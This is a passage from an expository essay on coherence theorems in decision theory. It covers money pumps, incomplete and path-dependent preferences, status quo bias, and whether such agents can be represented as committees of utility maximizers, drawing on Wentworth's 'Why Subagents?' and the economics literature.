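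The economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced a condition that excludes this case. An agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent if, whenever A₁ ≽ A₂, A₂ ≽ A₃, and so on down to Aₙ, the agent doesn't strictly prefer Aₙ to A₁. Bradley (2015) observes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that agents who satisfy this condition aren't vulnerable to money pumps.

Bradley cites a result of Suzumura's that explains why. Preferences satisfy the condition if and only if some complete and transitive ranking keeps all of them and fills in the gaps. If the agent accepts only trades for things it weakly prefers, it never moves down that ranking, so it can't get from A and $10 to A and $9.

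Suzumura consistency is weaker than transitivity. Bradley's example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only to within a range:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as no difference. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and not clearly worse at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. Her ranking is Suzumura consistent but not transitive, since transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol.

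If she had ranked Ann and Carol equally instead of leaving them unranked, her ranking would have the same form as the A, B and C case, and a series of trades could lead her round the cycle. So a gap in an agent's ranking can prevent exploitation that indifference would allow, provided the agent doesn't swap one unranked option for the other.

An agent that is merely indifferent could refuse to swap, which is one reason the classic money pump argument is limited. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the argument applies to cycles of strict preference and not to other failures of transitivity. Gustafsson tried to extend it in 2010 by replacing the three options with three lotteries and applying a dominance principle to them.

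An agent can also end up worse off even if it checks that each trade leaves it no worse off than before. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) studies choices that are at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. This requirement protects the agent if the status quo stays fixed, but if the status quo changes with each trade, the agent above can go from A to C and then from C to B, with neither trade making it worse off, and end up with something it likes less than A.

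### Adding up the prices

Prices make it easier to tell safe agents from exploitable ones. Let w(X→Y) be the most an agent would pay to move from X to Y. If someone would have to pay the agent to make the move, w is negative. We assume that w stays the same as the agent gets richer or poorer.

Now take any series of swaps that ends with the good the agent started with, and add up w for each swap. Three agents choosing between pepperoni and mushroom illustrate the possible results:

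| Agent | w(pepperoni→mushroom) | w(mushroom→pepperoni) | Sum round the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers mushroom | $2 | −$2 | $0 |
| Wants what it lacks | $2 | $2 | $4 |
| Clings to what it has | −$2 | −$2 | −$4 |

The agent that prefers mushroom has a utility function. We can set u(pepperoni) = 0 and u(mushroom) = 2, and each price is then the difference in utility. This works with any number of goods as long as every loop sums to zero. Pick a starting good S and let u(X) = w(S→X). The loop from S to X to Y and back to S gives

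w(S→X) + w(X→Y) + w(Y→S) = 0

The loop from S to Y and back gives w(Y→S) = −w(S→Y). Substituting this into the first equation, we get w(X→Y) = w(S→Y) − w(S→X) = u(Y) − u(X).

The agent that wants what it lacks would pay up to $2 for each swap. If a trader charges $1 per swap, the agent strictly prefers every trade. After ten swaps it has its original topping and $10 less. A trader can exploit any loop with a positive sum by charging slightly less than the agent's limit at each step.

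An agent can also lose money if it pays in only one direction. Someone who would pay $3 to switch from pepperoni to mushroom and then accept $2 to switch back has a loop sum of $1, and loses up to that amount each cycle.

The clinging agent demands $2 to swap in either direction, so a trader who takes it round the loop must pay it at least $4. More generally, an agent never pays more than w for any swap, so the total it pays round a loop can't exceed the sum of the w's. If no loop has a positive sum, the agent can't come back to the same good with less money. Yet the clinging agent is path-dependent and has no utility function, since its price for swapping pepperoni for mushroom would require u(mushroom) − u(pepperoni) to be −2, and its price for swapping back would require the same difference to be 2.

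It does have weak utility functions, now measured in dollars. If no loop has a positive sum, we can always find a function u that satisfies

w(X→Y) ≤ u(Y) − u(X)

for every pair of goods. To construct it, let u(X) be the largest total of w along any route to X from a fixed starting good. There is a largest total because going round a loop never adds to it. The inequality means that the agent never pays more for a move than the resulting rise in u. For the clinging agent, u(mushroom) − u(pepperoni) can be anything from −2 to 2. For the agent with a stable preference for mushroom it has to be exactly 2, and for the agent that wants what it lacks, no number works.

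The sums can mislead if money does affect tastes. A person with only $5 can't pay $100 for a ring, but if they owned the ring, they might refuse to sell it for $100. Their loop sum is negative, but they may have an ordinary utility function over rings and money together. An agent whose prices depend on more than its current holding may also have a positive sum the first time around the loop but not the second. The agent from the comments on *Why Subagents?* completes one losing cycle, notices, and stops, so it loses some money but nobody can drain it.

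### What counts as a loss

An agent that prefers the topping it has and an agent that prefers the one it lacks both reverse their preference when they swap toppings. We call only the second agent exploitable because it ends up with the same pizza and less money. That judgment assumes we can rank the end results without considering how the agent reached them.

The cycle disappears if we count the swaps as part of the outcome, as with the round trip through San Jose and Berkeley. That description is correct if the agent that wants what it lacks enjoys each swap and values it at more than $1. In that case, the agent has spent $10 on something it likes. We can say the agent lost $10 only if we assume that it would rather have the same pizza and more money, regardless of the swaps that led there.

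That addition seems reasonable for money, but it isn't always clear which of two end results is worse. After one swap, the agent has mushroom and has paid $1. By the preferences it had before the swap, it has gained $1, because mushroom was worth $2 more to it than pepperoni. By the preferences it has now, it has lost $3, because pepperoni is worth $2 more to it and it has paid $1. After the second swap, it has pepperoni again and has paid $2, so it has lost $2 by either set of preferences.

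Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, gives a definition that fits this difference. One outcome is unambiguously worse than another if every preference the agent might have ranks it lower. His example is Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. When Joe is unhappy he thinks the ticket is worth more than £11, and when he is happy he thinks it's worth less than £9. If he buys it unhappy and sells it happy, he has lost £2 and has no ticket, which he would consider worse than doing nothing in either mood.

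Sugden nevertheless thinks that Joe can value having both options. Joe wanted to buy the ticket and bought it, then wanted to sell it and sold it, and he needn't disown either choice. This defends letting people act on unstable preferences, but Joe still lost money, and someone who offered him the same trades every day would keep making a profit.

The need for a stable standard also affects how we should describe the clinging agent. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects to treating a person as a different agent, with different preferences, for each set of holdings. He argues that we then can't judge whether the person's decisions make them better or worse off. This is a reason to prefer Wentworth's second description of the pizza agent, in which it has one incomplete ranking throughout. With that ranking, we can at least say that both toppings together are better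 than either alone, whichever pizza the agent has now.

### People who keep what they have

Economists studied clinging agents long before Wentworth's pizza example, mostly because people often behave like them. Munro and Sugden (2001) review the evidence in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*. In a well-known experiment, Jack Knetsch randomly gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar. A few minutes later they could exchange one for the other, but both groups strongly tended to keep what they had.

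Surveys have also found that the least people will accept to give something up is often several times the most they would pay to get it. If someone buys a mug and sells it again, the sum of w around the loop is the buying price minus the selling price. When the selling price is higher, the sum is negative, so these people are in the same position as the clinging agent. Wealth could explain some of the gap, as with the ring, but Munro and Sugden report that the gap also appears in experiments designed to control for wealth.

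Mandler argues that an agent that can't compare all its options can rationally protect itself by keeping the status quo unless someone offers it something unambiguously better. Its choices may then be intransitive even though its preferences aren't. Mandler developed the idea in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) and returned to it in *The Rationality of Choice* (2025).

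The pizza agent shows how this happens. Let mushroom⁺ be mushroom with a penny added. The agent makes these choices:

- Holding pepperoni, it refuses mushroom⁺.
- Holding mushroom, it accepts mushroom⁺.
- Holding mushroom, it refuses pepperoni.

The agent's choices appear to form a cycle only when we combine choices made from different starting points. An economist who treated every choice as a preference would conclude that the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom⁺, mushroom⁺ to mushroom, and mushroom to pepperoni. To exploit this cycle with a money pump, someone would have to get the agent to trade mushroom⁺ for pepperoni, and the agent will refuse.

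In *Economics without Preferences*, Mandler describes such agents as having a band of valuations for a good, so that gaining a little more of it is worth less to them than losing the same amount. This corresponds to the clinging agent's range from −2 to 2. He also warns that agents who can't compare their options put their other goals at risk, including material wealth, if they choose between those options arbitrarily. So the protection comes from the rule of staying put, and incomplete preferences alone don't provide it. (Staying put may not be the only protection: Sami Petersen proves some formal results about others in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.)

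Other economists have built models of the same behaviour, including Masatlioglu and Ok in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005). Gerasimou (2015) derives this behaviour from a single acyclic, usually incomplete preference relation that doesn't change with the status quo. If that relation is complete, his model becomes ordinary rational choice.

Munro and Sugden take the opposite approach. They assume that a person has a complete and transitive ranking for each reference point, which may be what the person currently owns, and that the ranking can change with the reference point. These assumptions don't rule out a money pump, so Munro and Sugden add a condition called weak acyclicity: if a person would willingly make a series of exchanges leading from x to y, judging each one from their holdings at the time, then they don't strictly prefer x when they hold y. This condition is close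 to Suzumura consistency, but it allows the reference point to move.

Their theory avoids money pumps only because it assumes weak acyclicity. They defend this assumption by arguing that reluctance to leave the status quo makes each step of a cycle less likely, and that people in markets might learn not to have preferences that others can exploit. They prove that some preferences satisfy all their conditions and also fit the known evidence about reference points, so we can accept that evidence without concluding that people can be money-pumped.

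But reluctance to swap doesn't by itself rule out cycles. Munro and Sugden show this with an example that fits an earlier theory by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A person can have one of three bundles of two goods: x = (1, 3), y = (2, 2) or z = (3, 1). The person gains 2 units of utility by moving from x to y, 2 by moving from y to z and 3 by moving from z back to x, and so is happy to go round the cycle.

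The same figures give the reverse moves as −4 from y to x, −4 from z to y, and −5 from x to z. If each unit is worth $1, every loop between two bundles sums to −$2, so this person favors what they already have in any test with just two options. But the loop from x to y to z and back to x sums to $7. Experiments like the one with mugs and chocolate bars compare only two goods, so they can't rule out such a cycle. Munro and Sugden say they know of no evidence for cycles of this kind, which in a market would cause goods to circulate endlessly.

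They also ask where a person with reference-dependent preferences who can keep trading at fixed prices will end up. They assume that the person doesn't foresee how each trade will change their preferences, and that in each period the person takes a reasonable share of the gains available. The person's holdings then approach the set of "reflexive optima". A reflexive optimum is a bundle that is the best affordable choice when that same bundle is the reference point.

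There may be many such bundles, in which case the final result can depend on the starting point. But in one family of preferences that Munro and Sugden work out in detail, there is only one such bundle for any given budget. The person's reluctance to trade fades as the trades get smaller, and every exchange they accept leaves them at least as well off according to a single long-run utility function. They might refuse a large swap from either of two starting bundles and still reach the same final bundle from both through a series of small trades. A trader could move the pizza agent this way, one slice at a time, only if its reluctance also faded for small swaps. Mandler's agents may have a band of valuations at every bundle, and those that do would stay where they were.

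## Can such an agent be described as a committee of utility maximizers?

As Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?*, we can describe an agent with finitely many options and no cycles in its preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. The committee accepts a change if and only if it lowers no member's utility. The argument works for any agent with transitive preferences, but it shows less about the agent's internal structure than the word "subagents" suggests.

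### Everyone has a veto

The pizza agent's committee has two members. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Going from cheese to pepperoni raises the first member's utility and doesn't affect the second's, so the committee accepts. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom lowers the first member's utility from 1 to 0, and swapping back lowers the second's by the same amount. The committee therefore keeps whichever of these two toppings it has, but it will trade either pizza for one with both.

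No one can pump this committee for money if both members also like money. The committee never accepts a trade that lowers the sum of their utilities, and ending up with the same pizza and less money would lower it.

To build a committee for any finite set of options, we first add every preference that follows from the others by transitivity. Wentworth includes this step in his definition, since his agent prefers B to A whenever a chain of preferences leads from A to B. If the agent still leaves two options X and Y unranked, we can add a made-up preference for Y over X without creating a cycle. A cycle would need a chain of real preferences leading from Y up to X, in which case the agent would already prefer X to Y.

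Since there is no cycle, the numbering procedure from the previous section still works and produces a ranking that keeps all of the agent's preferences and puts Y above X. Adding the opposite made-up preference instead produces a ranking with X above Y. We do this for every unranked pair and make each ranking a member of the committee. If the agent prefers B to A, every member agrees. If the agent has no preference between two options, one member will veto a swap in one direction and another will veto the reverse.

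For the pizza agent, this gives the two weak utility functions from the first section. Each one alone adds a preference between the toppings that the agent lacks, but a committee of both has no such preference.

The transitivity step excludes some agents that are safe from money pumps. Bradley's teacher ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, but leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Any committee that makes the first two comparisons the same way must also rank Ann above Carol, so no committee matches the teacher's preferences exactly.

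The clinging agent, which demands $2 to swap toppings in either direction, can be described as a committee of two utility maximizers. One member values pepperoni at $2 more than mushroom, and the other values mushroom at $2 more than pepperoni. Either swap costs one of them $2, so the committee demands $2 to make it.

For path-dependent agents, Wentworth applies the same method to full states. The traveller who prefers New York after Washington and Boston after Philadelphia has four full states, and two members are enough. From worst to best, they rank the states as follows:

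- The Philadelphia enthusiast: Boston (from Washington), New York (from Washington), New York (from Philadelphia), Boston (from Philadelphia).
- The Washington enthusiast: New York (from Philadelphia), Boston (from Philadelphia), Boston (from Washington), New York (from Washington).

The committee members agree on where to go after each stop but disagree on every comparison between a Washington journey and a Philadelphia one. This disagreement leaves the gap that Wentworth says the traveller's preferences must have.

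### How many members?

The construction above uses two members for every unranked pair, which is usually far more than necessary. The order dimension is the smallest number of rankings whose unanimous agreement reproduces the agent's preferences. It is at most the size of the largest set of options in which the agent has no preference between any two, a well-known limit mentioned in *The dimension of sparse and co-sparse random graph orders* (Gao and Kumar, 2025).

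This limit can be much too high. Suppose a pizzeria has ten toppings, and the agent always wants to add toppings but never gives one up. There are 1,024 possible pizzas, and 252 of them have exactly five toppings. The agent has no preference between any two of those 252, but ten members, one for each topping, are enough to represent its preferences over the whole menu.

The committee also never needs more members than half the number of options, if there are at least four options. *The Dimension of Random Ordered Sets* (Erdos, Kierstead and Trotter, 1991) credits this limit to Hiraguchi and gives an example that reaches it. For pizza, the example is a menu of only the ten pizzas with a single topping and the ten with every topping but one. The committee still needs ten members for these 20 pizzas.

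The agent has no preference between a pizza with only olives and one with everything but olives, so some member must rank only-olives higher. That member can't also rank only-onions above everything-but-onions. Everything-but-onions includes olives, so the member must rank it above only-olives. Everything-but-olives includes onions, so the member must rank it above only-onions. The ranking would then be circular: only-olives would be below everything-but-onions, which would be below only-onions, which would be below everything-but-olives, which would be below only-olives. Every topping therefore needs its own member.

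The reviewer who stated the thesis about coherence theorems also asked whether committees would have to be implausibly large. The number of states of the world is exponential in the number of atoms. If order dimension grew faster than the logarithm of the number of states, the number of committee members would therefore grow faster than the number of atoms. The reviewer used a result about random orders that Bollobás and Brightwell proved in *The dimension of random graph orders*.

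In their model, we number the options from 1 to n. For each pair, we add a preference for the higher-numbered option with probability p, and then fill in whatever follows by transitivity. For a fixed p, the dimension of a large random order almost certainly lies between these values, up to a factor that approaches 1:

√(ln n / ln(1/(1−p))) and √(4 ln n / (3 ln(1/(1−p))))

The comment quotes this formula correctly, and it matches the version in Gao and Kumar, who add an upper limit on p that doesn't affect fixed values. But the comment's worked figures are wrong. For p = 0.5, it gives an upper bound of 2.43√(log n), which should be 1.39√(ln n) with natural logarithms. For p = 0.01, it gives 15.1 to 20.2 times √(log n), which should be about 10.0 to 11.5. The commenter seems to have moved the 4/3 outside the square root and used base-10 logarithms for part of the calculation.

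These corrections don't change how quickly the committee grows with the number of states. If 300 yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are 2³⁰⁰ states, and at p = 0.5 the formula gives about 17 to 20 members. For a world described down to its atoms, the number of members would be roughly the square root of the number of atoms. The commenter considered this far too many for a model of a human, though they could physically fit.

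However, the model describes an agent with hardly any preference gaps. According to the comment, real agents should have a high p, because refusing a large share of trades is probably bad for reward. But p is the chance of a preference between two options *before* we apply transitivity, which then fills in almost all the missing preferences. Two options d places apart have d − 1 others between them, and each of those links them with probability p². If we add up the chances that no link exists, we find that at p = 0.5 an option is unranked against at most four others on average, however many options there are. Even at p = 0.01, the average is below 20,000, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ options.

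The answer is completely different if all possible orders on n labelled options are equally likely, a case that Erdos and colleagues also consider. Almost all of these orders have a dimension close to n/4, which for 2³⁰⁰ states means a committee of about 2²⁹⁸ members. An agent with such an order ranks only about three-eighths of all pairs, according to a result that Gao and Kumar credit to Kleitman and Rothschild.

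Someone replying to the review comment pointed out that human preferences aren't a random sample of all possible orders. We can care only so much about small changes in the world, and we tend to care about the same things we use to understand and predict it. They expected this to reduce the number of committee members dramatically, perhaps exponentially.

This seems right compared with the n/4 result. Someone who compares cars by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style, and refuses to trade any of these off against the others, needs at most four committee members for any number of cars. But structured preferences don't always need a smaller committee than random ones. With 300 toppings, the pizza agent needs 300 members for its 2³⁰⁰ pizzas, whereas the first random model needs about 20. The number depends on how many things the agent refuses to trade off. If the car buyer decides what better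 fuel efficiency is worth in dollars, a single member can represent both price and fuel efficiency.

### A market with two traders

Wentworth's leading example is a financial market, whose members we can identify without looking at the market's preferences. He claims that nobody can exploit a market even though it has no utility function, which economists call the nonexistence of a representative agent.

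Suppose Alice and Bob are the only traders in a market for peppers and mushrooms. Alice values peppers twice as much as mushrooms, and Bob values mushrooms twice as much as peppers. If p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms that a trader has, their utilities are:

- Alice: ln p + ½ ln m
- Bob: ½ ln p + ln m

The market has 30 of each good, and an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom. If Alice owns everything, she gains ln(31/30), or about 0.033, from the extra pepper and loses about 0.017 from the missing mushroom, so the market accepts. If Bob owns everything, he gains about 0.016 and loses about 0.034, so the market refuses. An observer who sees only the totals, which are the same in both cases, sees the market accept the offer in one case and refuse it in the other.

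The example still works when each trader owns some of both goods. If Alice has 24 peppers and 15 mushrooms, and Bob has 6 peppers and 15 mushrooms, both value one more pepper at 1.25 mushrooms. They therefore have no reason to trade with each other, and Alice will accept the outsider's offer. If Alice instead has 15 peppers and 6 mushrooms, and Bob has 15 peppers and 24 mushrooms, both value one more pepper at only 0.8 mushrooms, and any way of splitting the outsider's trade between them would make at least one of them worse off.

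The full state of this market is a list of who owns what, and its two coordinates are Alice's utility and Bob's. Wentworth's rule is that the market accepts an outside trade if the traders can divide it up so that none of them loses. The market will never take a pepper from Bob and give it to Alice for nothing, which is why Wentworth says that it has no preference between distributions of wealth. (This assumes that the traders haven't signed contracts with each other about future trades, which could change what they accept.)

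So far the two markets have differed because they started with different owners. Price changes can also produce the difference. Suppose Alice and Bob can now trade with outsiders at a changing price, and each starts with wealth worth 30 mushrooms when a pepper costs one mushroom. With these utilities, Alice always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in peppers and Bob keeps one-third. If the price of a pepper rises to 2 mushrooms and returns to 1, each ends up 11% richer. If it rises to 2, then 4, and returns to 1, Alice ends up 39% richer and Bob 33% richer. After the second path, the market holds a slightly larger share of its wealth in peppers because Alice is now richer than Bob.

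The condition under which the distribution of wealth doesn't matter is named after the economist W. M. Gorman. Let vᵢ be the highest utility that trader i can reach with wealth wᵢ at given prices. Total demand depends only on total wealth if we can write every trader's utility as

vᵢ(prices, wᵢ) = aᵢ(prices) + b(prices)·wᵢ

where a can differ between traders but b must be the same for all of them. In practice this means that everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. A dollar that moves from Bob to Alice then reduces his purchases by exactly as much as it increases hers, as long as both can still afford what the formula has them buy. Our traders fail this condition, because Alice would spend two-thirds of the dollar on peppers and Bob only one-third.

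Gorman's condition is hard to meet, since rich and poor people don't usually spend an extra dollar in the same way. But it concerns only what the market buys and sells. If Alice and Bob had identical tastes, the market's visible trades would fit a single utility function. Each of them would still veto giving goods to the other, so the market still wouldn't move from one distribution of wealth to another, but an outsider trading with it could ignore this.

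### Committees that face risk

Rankings don't tell us what a committee would do with lotteries. For that, each member needs a utility function whose relative differences are meaningful, and the natural rule is that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M if and only if every member does:

L ≽ M if and only if E_L[u] ≥ E_M[u] for every u in U

U is the set of the members' utility functions, and E_L[u] is the expected value of u under L. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) proves that such a set exists if the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms except Completeness, and that the set is essentially unique.

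*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) gives conditions for describing an agent as a committee of utility maximizers when each lottery has finitely many possible prizes. The agent's preferences must be transitive and satisfy Independence, every lottery must be at least as good as itself, and a preference that holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries must also hold at its limit. Leonetti proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient if we can list the outcomes, even in an infinite list, but not sufficient if we can't.

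For finitely many outcomes, the proof is geometric. Independence implies that whether the agent accepts M in exchange for L depends only on the changes in the probabilities. We can treat each set of changes as an arrow. If the agent accepts two arrows, it also accepts any mixture of them, and any longer or shorter arrow in the same direction as either. The accepted arrows therefore form a convex cone, and the limit condition means that the cone includes its boundary. We can produce any such cone by cutting space with a collection of planes through the origin and keeping one side of each. Each plane corresponds to a utility function, and the arrows on the side we keep are the changes that don't lower its expected value. If the agent can compare every pair of lotteries and isn't indifferent among all of them, one plane is enough, which gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's result.

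When the pizza committee chooses between lotteries, the sizes of its members' utilities matter as well as their order. With the utilities in the first table, a coin toss between cheese and both toppings has an expected utility of ½ for each member, as does a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom. The committee is therefore indifferent between the two tosses. If each member assigned the pizza with both toppings a utility of 1.5 instead of 1, the committee would prefer the first toss, though its preferences between pizzas would not change.

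Finitely many outcomes also no longer guarantee a finite committee. With four outcomes, the arrows fill a three-dimensional space, and the cone can be round. No finite number of flat cuts produces a round cone, so this agent's committee needs infinitely many members.

Wentworth conjectured that, given a suitable notion of exploitability under uncertainty, a committee of Bayesian utility maximizers can represent any unexploitable path-dependent system. He called this a wide-open problem. The theorem of Dubra and colleagues gives a committee representation, but it assumes Independence, whereas Wentworth wanted to start from unexploitability.

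Preferences without cycles can still violate Independence. People who take the certain $2,400 in one of Allais's problems and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the other may rank all lotteries from worst to best without a cycle. No unanimous committee of expected-utility maximizers can match their choices, because every such committee satisfies Independence. Gustafsson has a money-pump argument for Independence, but he also has one for Completeness. To prove the conjecture, we would need a standard of exploitability that counts Allais's choosers as exploitable but not agents with incomplete preferences.

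Wentworth's committee members would also have to be Bayesian, with their own beliefs, whereas lotteries come with known probabilities. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) gives axioms under which the members can differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. Such a committee could refuse a bet because its members disagree about who will win, even if they all want the same prize.

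Separating beliefs from tastes takes strong axioms. *The shape of incomplete preferences* starts from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, then drops Completeness and the axiom that a prize has the same value whatever happens. The agent can then be described as a committee whose members may value a prize differently depending on which event occurs. Restoring the second axiom guarantees only that at least one member has a separate probability and utility function. Guaranteeing a committee made up entirely of such members requires a stronger axiom. These results also assume axioms on preferences, so they don't show that an unexploitable agent must satisfy those axioms.

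### Are the members real?

A commenter on *Why Subagents?* worried that the argument proves too much. People who say that the mind consists of subagents usually mean more than that its preferences have gaps but no cycles. Wentworth replied that having no cycles is already a major constraint on behaviour. He's right that the committee description rules out some agents, since no unanimous committee can represent the job candidate who cycles through the dean's three contracts. But this only tests for cycles, and Mandler's agent, a single person who can't compare some options and keeps the status quo, passes the test too.

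The traveller example shows that we may learn little about an agent by describing it as a committee. Nothing in the example suggests that part of this person loves Washington and another part loves Philadelphia. We added those members so that they would disagree about choices the traveller never faces. The Washington enthusiast's utility function is the one from the second section, which gave the four journeys utilities from 0 to 3. This member alone would make every choice between New York and Boston that the traveller makes.

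Different committees can also match the same preferences. Suppose an agent has no preference among three pizzas, A, B and C, each with a single topping. A committee with the rankings ABC and CBA reproduces this, and so does one with BCA and ACB, but the two committees have no members in common. Even if the agent contained three drives, one for each topping, the order dimension would still be two.

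Choices between gambles would reveal more. An agent with those three drives would refuse every swap between different lotteries over the three pizzas, since any swap makes one of the toppings less likely. No committee of two expected-utility maximizers can do this. With three outcomes, each swap can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. Each member accepts the arrows in half of the plane, and any two halves overlap, so there is always a swap that both members accept. Gambles can therefore show that we need at least three utility functions, but still not that there are three subagents. Leonetti mentions that the set of utility functions could also represent one person who is unsure about their own future tastes or attitudes to risk.

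A committee of utility maximizers can still be exploited if it decides by majority vote instead of unanimity. If three members rank the dean's contracts ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the same cycle that cost the candidate $60. More generally, Leonetti proves that a family of committees can represent any preferences that satisfy Independence and under which each lottery is at least as good as itself, even if the preferences contain cycles. The agent weakly prefers L to M if and only if every committee in the family has at least one member who does. For majority voting among three people, the committees are the three possible pairs.

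The argument may not apply to minds, because it's unclear whether parts of a mind have vetoes. One commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggested that a majority or plurality of subagents might decide what gets our attention. Another replied that a few subagents may be strong enough to block a particular decision, so the process looks unanimous if we ignore those that are too weak or don't care.

The objection doesn't apply to the market because we already know that Alice and Bob exist. They own separate goods and decide separately, and if Alice left with her peppers, we could predict which trades the market would start to refuse. Wentworth imagines investigating a human brain in a similar way, with a future AI that scans all the connections and works out the preferences they contain. He would bet on it finding several optimizers that negotiate with each other rather than just one. He also conjectures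 that evolution reaches committee-like behaviour mainly through committee-like architecture, but the representation can't support this claim about selection. To test the bet, we would have to find a part of the brain that, when disabled, makes the person give up one refusal, such as the refusal to trade mushrooms for pepperoni, and keep the others.

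## Does a path-dependent agent pass up sure gains?

An agent that refuses to swap two things in either direction passes up a sure gain whenever someone would pay it to make both swaps. The pizza agent missed two cents this way. The clinging agent, which demands $2 for either swap, can miss more. If a trader offers $1.50 for each swap, it refuses both, but accepting them would have left it with the same pizza and $3 more.

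An agent with a preferential gap between the toppings, meaning no preference either way, could trade mushroom for pepperoni and a dollar, then trade back for mushroom and another dollar, without going against any of its preferences. The pizza agent misses this gain because it refuses to trade whenever it has a preferential gap. The same policy protects it from money pumps.

### Two offers and a side payment

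Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection in a conversation with Wentworth about markets. They agreed that to have a utility function, a system must be opportunistic as well as unexploitable. For example, an agent that won't give up a mushroom for one pepper should be willing to give up a pepper for two mushrooms, because accepting both trades would leave it with one more mushroom than refusing both.

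Wentworth still thought that competition eliminates exploitable systems but not path-dependent ones. Soares answered that a system avoids passing up sure gains by avoiding path dependence. He also suggested that a market has preferences over who owns what, so it's a mistake to look for a utility function over the total amounts of peppers and mushrooms.

Wentworth replied with two offers that specify who gains and who loses. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, so the market refuses both. Soares pointed out that Alice and Bob could accept both offers if Alice then gave Bob a pepper:

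| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First offer | −1 pepper | +2 mushrooms |
| Second offer | +3 peppers | −2 mushrooms |
| Side payment | −1 pepper | +1 pepper |
| Total | +1 pepper | +1 pepper |

This requires Alice and Bob to trade with each other on terms other than the market price. Soares expected capable traders to fight for a way to do this, and thought they could gain even if they found none. Suppose Alice and Bob know the market will get one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other the reverse happens. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

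Both traders end up better off in the peppers case, but in the million-dollar case one of them ends up a dollar poorer and would have done better to veto the offer once they knew which one it was. In the million-dollar case, both gain only from the point of view they had when they made the agreement.

Wentworth also asked how the traders would decide which offers to accept. They can't add up their utilities, because multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten would change the total without changing what she wants. Soares agreed that the utility functions aren't enough and said the traders also need some idea of what is fair. For instance, they could aim for a deal that gives each of them a utility halfway between those of their worst and best deals. Rescaling anyone's utilities wouldn't change which deals meet that standard.

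Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. For example, a pancreas and a thalamus won't start trading energy just because someone has shown that both would benefit. Wentworth still bet that "unexploitable" describes most humans better than a utility function does.

### John and David's contract

Soares's argument led Wentworth to withdraw his original claim about the pizza agent. *Why Not Subagents?* says his earlier model of markets was wrong because it let traders exchange goods but not sign contracts. It also argues that a system with gaps in its preferences can do better, by its original preferences, if it commits in advance to filling some of those gaps. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that someone else should make rigorous.

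In their example, John and David have to share a pizza, and their utilities are:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few chances to replace their current pizza with another, chosen at random, and either of them can veto a replacement. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two toppings.

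*Why Not Subagents?* calls preferences like these strongly incomplete. An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if there are three options A, B and C such that:

- the agent prefers B to A;
- it has no preference between A and C;
- it has no preference between B and C.

Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The definition resembles the sweetening test for a gap, in which replacing A with the better option B still doesn't settle the comparison with C.

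The original pizza agent's preferences over its four pizzas aren't strongly incomplete, because its only gap is between pepperoni and mushroom, and it ranks each of the other two pizzas either above both or below both. Adding money makes its preferences strongly incomplete, because it prefers mushroom plus a penny to mushroom alone but has no preference between pepperoni and either of these.

John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto moves from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto moves from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then rank sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. But if they expect many chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni and few to move from mushroom to anchovy, the contract is a bad deal for David, because he would lose anchovy much more often than he gained it.

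### Why the contract uses chance

To fix this, they can make the promises random. When they sign, they draw random numbers to decide whether each promise applies. Let p be the probability that John's promise applies, which adds a preference for C over A, and let q be the probability that David's does, which adds a preference for B over C. They choose p and q as follows:

1. Work out how often they would end up with C if both promises always applied (p = q = 1), and compare this with how often they would have it without a contract.
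2. If they would have C more often, keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0 they would have C less often than without a contract, so some value in between leaves the frequency unchanged.
3. If they would have C less often, keep p at 1 and lower q until the frequency is unchanged.

They then end up with C exactly as often as before, but sometimes with B instead of A.

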